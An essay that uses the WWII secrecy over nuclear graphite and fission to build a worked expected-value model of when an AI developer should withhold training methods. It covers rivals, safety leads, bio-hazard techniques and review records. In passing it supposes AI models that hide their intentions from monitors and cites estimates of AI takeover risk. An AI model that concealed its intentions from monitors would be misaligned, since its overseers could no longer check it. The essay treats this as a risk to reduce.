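Germany gave up on graphite and tried to build a reactor with heavy water, which it never had enough of. Heisenberg later blamed Bothe's experiment. Weart thought that publishing Fermi's value might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, dispute this. They translated the German reports and simulated Bothe's experiment with modern data. Both sides had used a scattering cross section about a fifth too low. Fermi's 3.0 was close to the modern value, but he had almost certainly reached it through errors that cancelled out. A repeat in 1942 gave 4.9. The table shows their corrected figures for the graphites, with impurities expressed as the amount of boron that would absorb as many neutrons.

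| Material | Impurities (parts per million by mass) | Absorption (millibarns) |
|---|---|---|
| Siemens graphite, tested by Bothe | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| AGX, an ordinary American graphite | 3.4 | 5.5 |
| Speer, made from Pennsylvanian coke | 1.9 | 4.5 |
| AGOT, made for the first reactor | 1.4 | 4.1 |
| Pure carbon | 0 | 3.2 |

Bothe was therefore right that German graphite wouldn't work as a moderator. Manufacturers make graphite from coke, and extra heating removes most impurities but not the boron. The Americans succeeded because they found an unusually pure petroleum coke in Pennsylvania, but not until the winter of 1941–42, well over a year after Fermi's measurement. Until then, Fermi and Szilard were seriously considering other moderators. Germany had received no American petroleum coke since January 1940, and its steelmakers were short of every kind of coke.

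The German army also knew most of what it could have learned from Fermi's paper. In its review of February 1942, it acknowledged that Bothe's graphite contained boron and that pure carbon probably absorbed fewer neutrons, but judged a purer product practically impossible to make. That year a German journal printed 3 millibarns as carbon's absorption by mistake, and the programme stayed with heavy water.

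Weart's argument is still partly persuasive. An American figure for graphite's neutron absorption, published in spring 1940, would have appeared before Bothe's test and might have led German physicists to look for purer graphite sooner. A Siemens manager told Heisenberg after the war that the firm could have supplied some. Park and colleagues suspect that he meant a small quantity of heat-treated graphite, which would still have contained boron. Fermi's reactor needed far more graphite, about 350 tons.

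The safety argument fails here mainly at its second premise, that a rival would use the method. Germany wanted to use it but lacked the material. But nobody in New York could have known this in 1940, and the physicists gave up little by withholding one number. According to MIRI's summary, Grace concludes that Szilard's efforts probably slowed Germany in expectation but may not have mattered much, since the German programme fell far behind for unrelated reasons. That seems right, and it makes withholding the graphite value a good decision that probably had little effect.

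Secrecy also had drawbacks. Joliot's colleagues escaped to England when France fell, and the British adopted their preference for heavy water. Weart thinks the withheld measurement could have changed the British approach too. In Germany the army circulated reports on a need-to-know basis, and Bothe apparently never learned directly of Hanle's boron result. Park and colleagues calculate that Bothe would have got 5.0 millibarns for carbon, almost exactly the American figure, if he had used that result and the scattering value he adopted in 1944. Secrecy within a programme can thus let an error persist, as it might at an AI company where few people can see the training records.

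### What Soviet physicists inferred from silence

Soviet physicists needed Fermi's result less than Weart supposed. According to *An Early History of Heavy Water*, by October 1939 two of them had named carbon and heavy water as the only feasible moderators. They lacked uranium, and Igor Kurchatov sent young colleagues to buy uranium nitrate from photographic shops.

One of Kurchatov's collaborators, Georgy Flyorov, had helped discover in 1940 that uranium sometimes splits without being struck by a neutron. After the German invasion, while serving in the air force near Voronezh, he went to the university library to see how foreign physicists had responded to the discovery. Everyone he knew to be working on fission no longer appeared in the journals. He concluded, correctly, that the Americans had a secret project, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin urging a Soviet one.

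Flyorov's letter may not have been decisive. According to a 1995 review in The New York Review of Books of David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb*, Soviet spies had also obtained a British committee's report that a bomb was feasible, along with information about a German project. Stalin put Kurchatov in charge of a programme that October, but it moved slowly until August 1945, when Stalin ordered a crash programme after the Americans bombed Hiroshima.

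Open publication had already alerted Soviet scientists. In February 1941, the *Letter from V.A. Maslov to People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR* called for military work on uranium, citing recent research, most of it published abroad. Joliot's paper prompted letters to two governments soon after it appeared, whereas Flyorov's letter came almost two years after American censorship began. Silence can alert a rival, but in this case publication alerted rivals faster.

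Flyorov could draw his conclusion because a whole field had stopped publishing at once, whereas he could have learned nothing from one missing paper. AI developers have withheld so much since 2023 that one more unpublished method is unlikely to stand out, although it might be noticed if they suddenly stopped publishing on a subject they still discuss openly.

### What the lead achieved

Szilard saw a German bomb as the catastrophe to avoid, and thought the way to avoid it was to build one first. By early 1942 the German army had decided that uranium work wouldn't be decisive in the war and handed it to a civilian ministry. The Americans sped up, giving graphite for the reactor priority over all other war production, and Fermi started a chain reaction in Chicago on 2 December 1942. They tested a bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered, and used two against Japan in August.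 They had been much further ahead of Germany than they had thought, but they used their lead to build faster.

The American lead over the Soviet Union lasted four years, until the Soviets tested their first bomb in August 1949. Bostrom hopes a lead in AI might allow an agreement, among other things, but the nuclear lead didn't produce one. When the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, Stalin suspected a plan to make the American monopoly permanent. He also feared that Washington would use the monopoly to dictate the postwar settlement, which gave him a reason to build a bomb quickly.

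Those four years don't measure how long secrecy delayed the Soviets, because the spy Klaus Fuchs had given them a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Much of the knowledge was hard to contain anyway. Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy* describes nine physicists at the University of Pennsylvania who set out in autumn 1945 to learn how the bomb worked and then published the details.

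### How far the comparison with AI holds

AI Impacts, a research group, lists Szilard's patent among the closer precedents for early action on AI risk, partly because the threat was new and people probably expected it to arrive suddenly. The philosopher Toby Ord (2022) compares the bomb's history to another traveller's account of a nearby land, and advises against using it as a map.

In 1939 Szilard and a few friends could reach most of the important laboratories by letter and cable. AI has many more specialists, who move between competing companies and take what they know with them. Breit's censorship was voluntary and began before America entered the war, but he could appeal to a common enemy. AI companies would have to withhold their methods in peacetime, with customers and investors to satisfy, and no single journal controls what they publish.

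The fission case is a poor guide to how much a rival would gain from publication, because fission work also depended on scarce materials. Knowing how few neutrons carbon absorbs would not have given Germany purer graphite. An efficient training method can partly make up for a shortage of chips, so a state short of chips could gain more from a published method than Germany would have gained from Fermi's measurement of carbon.

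Nobody sold reactors or bombs. Before Hiroshima, the only evidence available to outsiders without spies was that papers on fission had stopped appearing. Hiroshima demonstrated that a bomb could be built, and Stalin's slow programme became urgent. Selling an AI model likewise demonstrates that such a model can be built.

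## A worked decision about one training method

In April 1940 nobody in New York knew whether Germany could use a measurement of graphite. A developer with a new training method also has to guess about its rivals, but it can write down its guesses and see which ones determine whether it should withhold the method.

Suppose a frontier AI company finds a way to pretrain a model with a third of the compute previously needed. The method leaves little trace in the finished model. Several rivals have enough chips to use it and would do so immediately. Should the company withhold the method?

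### The calculation

The benefit of withholding is the amount by which it lowers the chance of a catastrophe:

*q* · *r* · *L* · *e*^(−*hT*)

Every number here is an assumption.

| Symbol | Meaning | Assumed value |
|---|---|---|
| *q* | Chance that the leader uses its lead for safety | 0.3 |
| *r* | Risk reduction per month of lead used that way | 0.5 percentage points |
| *L* | Months of advantage the method gives | 4.1 |
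| *h* | Monthly chance that rivals obtain the method | 0.1 |
| *T* | Months until the lead matters | 6 |

The first three numbers multiply to 0.615 points, the expected benefit if the method is still secret when the lead matters. Multiplying this by the last term, the 55 per cent chance that the method is still secret after six months, gives a benefit of about 0.34 points.

Assume that withholding also does 0.3 points of harm, 0.2 from lost safety research and 0.1 from greater mistrust between rivals. Its benefit then exceeds its harm by 0.04 points. If the lead matters only after 12 months, the benefit falls to 0.19 points and withholding does more harm than good. The benefit and harm are equal if the lead starts to matter at just over seven months.

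Some of these assumptions have better support than others. The value of *L* is the time an otherwise equal rival needs to make up a threefold disadvantage if effective compute grows 24-fold a year. The value of *h* is generous, because it gives the method an even chance of staying secret for seven months, whereas the central guess was that withholding a typical method delays a capable rival by three months. But a more efficient pretraining method is harder than most methods to infer from a product, so it could plausibly stay secret for longer.

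The record relevant to *q* shows that leading companies have given up weeks of their lead, but seldom months. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a plan for a responsible company that is 1 to 12 months ahead and willing to slow down for several months. But the plan itself predicts that companies will do something "much less reasonable" in practice.

The number with the least support is *r*. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7 per cent if countries cooperate closely and spend ten years on safety, and at 75 per cent if almost nobody makes a dedicated effort. Spread evenly over the ten years, the difference is 0.57 percentage points a month, close to the value assumed for *r*. But these are one researcher's estimates, and the two scenarios differ in political will as well as in time.

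### How the answer changes with *q* and *h*

The table gives the benefit in percentage points at *T* = 6. Withholding is the better choice where the benefit exceeds 0.3. In the last row, rivals have a 50% chance of getting the method in any three-month period.

| | *q* = 0.1 | *q* = 0.3 | *q* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *h* = 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| *h* = 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| *h* = 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.31 |

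A company with a one-in-ten chance of using its lead for safety should publish in all three rows. At *h* = 0.1, *q* has to be at least 27 per cent to justify withholding. If the secret is likely to last only about three months, even a company that will probably pause barely gains by withholding. Doubling *T* has the same effect as doubling *h*, because only their product matters.

The growth rate of effective compute matters about as much. If effective compute grows sixfold a year, *L* is 7.4 months and the benefit is 0.61 points. If it grows 200-fold a year, *L* is 2.5 months and the benefit is 0.21 points.

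A company that wants to keep the method for commercial reasons can easily get the answer it prefers. If it raises *q*, *r* and *L* by a fifth each, the benefit rises from 0.34 to 0.58 points, and nobody could show that the new estimates are wrong. The company should therefore settle its estimates before multiplying them, and it should ask an outsider to estimate *q*, because *q* is a judgment of the company's own character.

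### What the formula leaves out

The most serious omission is that the formula counts the outcome as zero when the leader doesn't use its lead for safety. Such a leader may use the cheaper method to build dangerous systems sooner. If it does so whenever it doesn't pause, and each month of lead spent this way adds 0.1 points of risk, the expected harm is 0.7 × 0.1 × 4.1 × 0.55, or 0.16 points. That reduces the net benefit to 0.18, which makes withholding the worse choice.

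The formula also assumes that the leader can spend the whole lead on safety. The *Distillation* describes a plan in which the company pauses when its AI could take over both AI research and safety work. The company spends most of its lead on that pause but keeps some, because the AIs that take over will still have competitors behind them. If it kept a quarter of the 4.1 months, the benefit would be 0.25 points, which is again too little.

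Other factors left out of the calculation favour withholding. A rival that obtains the method a month before the lead matters won't have trained a model with it by then. If adoption takes three months, the method has to stay secret for only three of the six months, and the benefit rises to 0.46. Keeping the method from a careless rival may also reduce the number of developers that can cause a catastrophe, even if the leader never pauses.

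A constant *r* is unrealistic too. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) models safety work as moderately productive before the decisive system exists and very productive for some weeks or months afterwards, when researchers can study the system itself. In the model, progress then stays fast for about another year before slowing. On this view, a month of lead is worth most just after the system is ready, which may be a long way off. Suppose the system is ready in 18 months and a month of work is then worth 2 points. The benefit of withholding is 0.3 × 2 × 4.1 × *e*^(−1.8), or 0.41 points, so withholding is the better choice even though the secret has only a 17 per cent chance of lasting that long. With *r* at 0.5, the benefit would be 0.10 points.

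Pausing also delays a safe superintelligence that might have saved lives. Bostrom counts 170,000 deaths a day, so a month's delay could mean up to about 5 million deaths, or 0.06 per cent of everyone alive. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, a pause that lowers its chance by 0.5 percentage points a month is worthwhile even to someone who cares only about people now living. But Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

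The 0.3-point harm from withholding depends on the kind of method. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that filtering training data can keep a model from learning about biological threats, and that outsiders who don't know what was in the data have trouble judging such effects. If the threefold saving comes from a new way of choosing text, secrecy harms safety research more than if it comes from a better rule for adjusting the weights. The company can also reduce the harm by showing the method to an embedded evaluator. If that halved the loss to safety research, the total would fall to 0.2 points and withholding would be the better choice for any *T* up to about 11 months.

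So many corrections are larger than 0.04 points that the sum can't settle this case, but it does show that the company has no good argument for keeping the method secret indefinitely. Because the company can publish later but can't undo publication, the sensible choice is to withhold the method for a few months and then reconsider.

### A method that mainly improves safety

Now suppose the method makes models less likely to hide their intentions from a monitor but saves only a little compute, with a multiplier of 1.1. Withholding it would preserve about 0.36 months of lead, which would lower the chance of catastrophe by 0.03 points if the other original assumptions stay the same. Suppose also that rivals would have a 50% chance of adopting the method if it were published, and that their adopting it would lower the chance of catastrophe by 1 point. Publishing would then lower the chance by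 an average of 0.5 points, more than withholding would, so the company should publish immediately.

The answer depends on how much time and money the method takes to use. The *Distillation* considers a leader that solves alignment and passes the solution to its competitors. They will use it if it takes little of either, but those racing hard won't if it slows them down. If the chance of adoption is only 5 per cent, withholding the method loses 0.05 points, which is still more than it gains. The leader should also be wary of assuming that rivals would fail to apply its safety work properly, an argument described in the plan as potentially self-serving.

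Withholding could be the better choice if the same paper also revealed a large capability gain that rivals could use without the safety part. With a multiplier of 2, the benefit of secrecy would be 0.21 points and the harm would be 0.05 points. In that case, the company should try to publish the safety part separately.

### A cheap technique useful to small malicious groups

The third method costs a few dollars to apply and makes open-weight models much better at a dangerous biological task. The formula doesn't fit this case because the company isn't trying to gain time for itself, so *q* and *L* are irrelevant. The danger begins on the day of publication.

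Suppose that publishing the technique would raise the chance of a mass-casualty attack over the next year by 0.5 percentage points if nobody else published it. Cheap experiments are easy to repeat, so suppose also that somebody else publishes it at a rate of 0.5 a month. The technique would then stay secret for an average of 17 per cent of the year, and withholding it would prevent 0.08 points of risk. At a rate of 0.1 a month, withholding would prevent 0.29 points. If withholding would add only 0.05 points of risk by weakening defenders' protection, the company should withhold in both cases, even if it never intends to slow down.

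Biologists have faced this kind of decision for longer. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) recommends weighing how much a finding would help good and bad actors, and disclosing it in the way that most disadvantages bad actors. For this technique, that could mean privately warning companies that are about to release weights. The paper also advises researchers to anticipate hazards before doing the work, which matters when the experiment takes only an afternoon.

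Further publicity can still do harm when information is already partly public. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* argues that each citation of a public hazard makes the dangerous details easier to find, and leaves out its own references for that reason. It also warns that a single well-meaning scientist can irreversibly release such information.

### When the most optimistic company decides

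Other companies may have found the same threefold saving. If four companies have the method and each decides alone whether to publish it, one overoptimistic estimate is enough to make it public. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse and compare it to an auction, in which the winner tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

In the main example, publishing is worse than withholding by 0.04 points. Suppose each company's estimate of that difference has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. Each company then has a 42 per cent chance of deciding to publish, and the chance that at least one of the four does is 89 per cent. The mistake does little harm here because the two options are nearly equal. If publishing were worse by 0.2 points, there would still be a 50 per cent chance that at least one company would publish.

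Similarly, in the late 1970s staff at the magazine *The Progressive* pieced together the hydrogen bomb's mechanism, which governments had kept secret, and printed it because they believed secrecy was fuelling the Cold War.

The curse also works in reverse when any one person can block an action. If four reviewers inside a company can each veto a paper, one overly pessimistic reviewer is enough to stop it. Methods that several companies know can therefore leak even while each company's own review holds back too much.

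A company should suspect the unilateralist's curse when it is about to publish something that others probably know and haven't published. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that it imagine a vote among everyone able to act, and go ahead only if a majority would agree. Alternatively, each actor can go ahead only if its estimate of the benefit exceeds a set margin, which on their assumptions should be 0.54 standard deviations even with only two actors. Discussing the decision with the others would be better, but a company can't ask its rivals about a secret method without revealing that it has one.

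*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* points out that the inaction of others is also a source of information. Inaction is less informative for training methods, because a rival that hasn't published a method may have decided against publishing or may never have had the idea.

The weight to give the curse depends on which way people already lean. Bostrom and colleagues accept that their advice would harm a group already too reluctant to act alone, and they discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers although most people with access to them would presumably have objected. Frontier companies make money from secrecy, so they already lean towards withholding. The curse is a better reason for caution in a university group, whose members build careers on being first to publish.

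### Mistaking a rival's lag for the effect of secrecy

A company may also overestimate the benefit of withholding by attributing a rival's entire eight-month lag to it, when most of that lag may come from differences in chips, money and staff. Putting *L* = 8 into the formula gives a benefit of 0.66 points, more than twice the downside.

Among the 809 models that Mertens and colleagues studied, training compute accounted for 32 per cent of the differences in score and developers' own techniques for 14 per cent, while 47 per cent was specific to individual models. These shares of the differences in score can't be read directly as shares of a delay. But if secrecy explained 14 per cent of an eight-month lag, *L* would be 1.1 months and the benefit 0.09 points. Those figures would cover all the company's secrets together, and the decision concerns only one.

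The company is making this mistake if it cites the same lag to justify withholding several different methods. The company can check by estimating how far behind the rival would be in six months if it received the paper tomorrow, and how far behind it would be without the paper. Only the difference between the two estimates belongs in the calculation.

### Never looking again

A decision to withhold a training method tends to last by default, because nobody has to do anything to continue it. Signs that this is happening are that no restriction in the log ever ends, and that the date given for the decisive period keeps moving later while the secrecy continues.

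Reviewing a decision to withhold can add more expected benefit than withholding does on its own. Suppose the company thinks *q* is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5, and expects an outside evaluator to find out which within a month. If *q* is 0.5, the company keeps withholding, for a net gain of 0.26 points. If *q* is 0.1, it publishes, having lost perhaps 0.02 points by waiting. The expected gain is 0.12 points, three times what the company would expect from withholding without a review.

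Intelligence agencies face a similar choice about whether to tell the manufacturer when they find a software flaw. CSE, Canada's signals intelligence agency, reviews each decision to keep a flaw secret at least every 12 months, and sooner if important new information appears. Twelve months between reviews is too long for a training method, because at *h* = 0.1 there is a 70 per cent chance that rivals will have the method by then.

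### What a decision record should contain

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a template for withholding parts of safety research. A committee that includes an independent reviewer describes who could misuse the material, how likely and how large the harm is, whether redaction or controlled access would reduce it, how much to disclose, and when to reconsider. If the description omits any of these, that is a reason to refuse the restriction. The members sign a public log entry. If someone challenges the decision, a committee with at least half new members reviews it again.

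A developer would have to adapt this template to cover more than misuse, because the danger from a large-run method comes mostly from rivals using it as intended, and depends on how the leader uses its lead time. The developer would also have to limit what it logs publicly, because an entry could alert rivals that there is something to find. It could name only a broad category in public and give the full record to an evaluator.

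The record should contain:

- the method, the parts withheld, who could use them and what harm could follow;
- each number in the calculation, with its range, its source and the value at which the decision would change;
- the safety work that the lead is meant to allow, and the event that will start it;
- what the company will disclose instead, and to whom;
- who decided, who disagreed, and what the company stands to earn from secrecy;
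- the date for reconsidering, and the events that would bring it forward, such as a rival's paper or the departure of someone who knows the method.

For the threefold saving, three months is a reasonable interval, because the original assumptions give rivals a 26 per cent chance of having the method by then. If the method is still secret then and the decisive period is three months away, the benefit of continuing has risen to 0.46 points and the company should keep withholding it. If the decisive period has moved to a year away, the benefit is 0.19 points and the company should publish.
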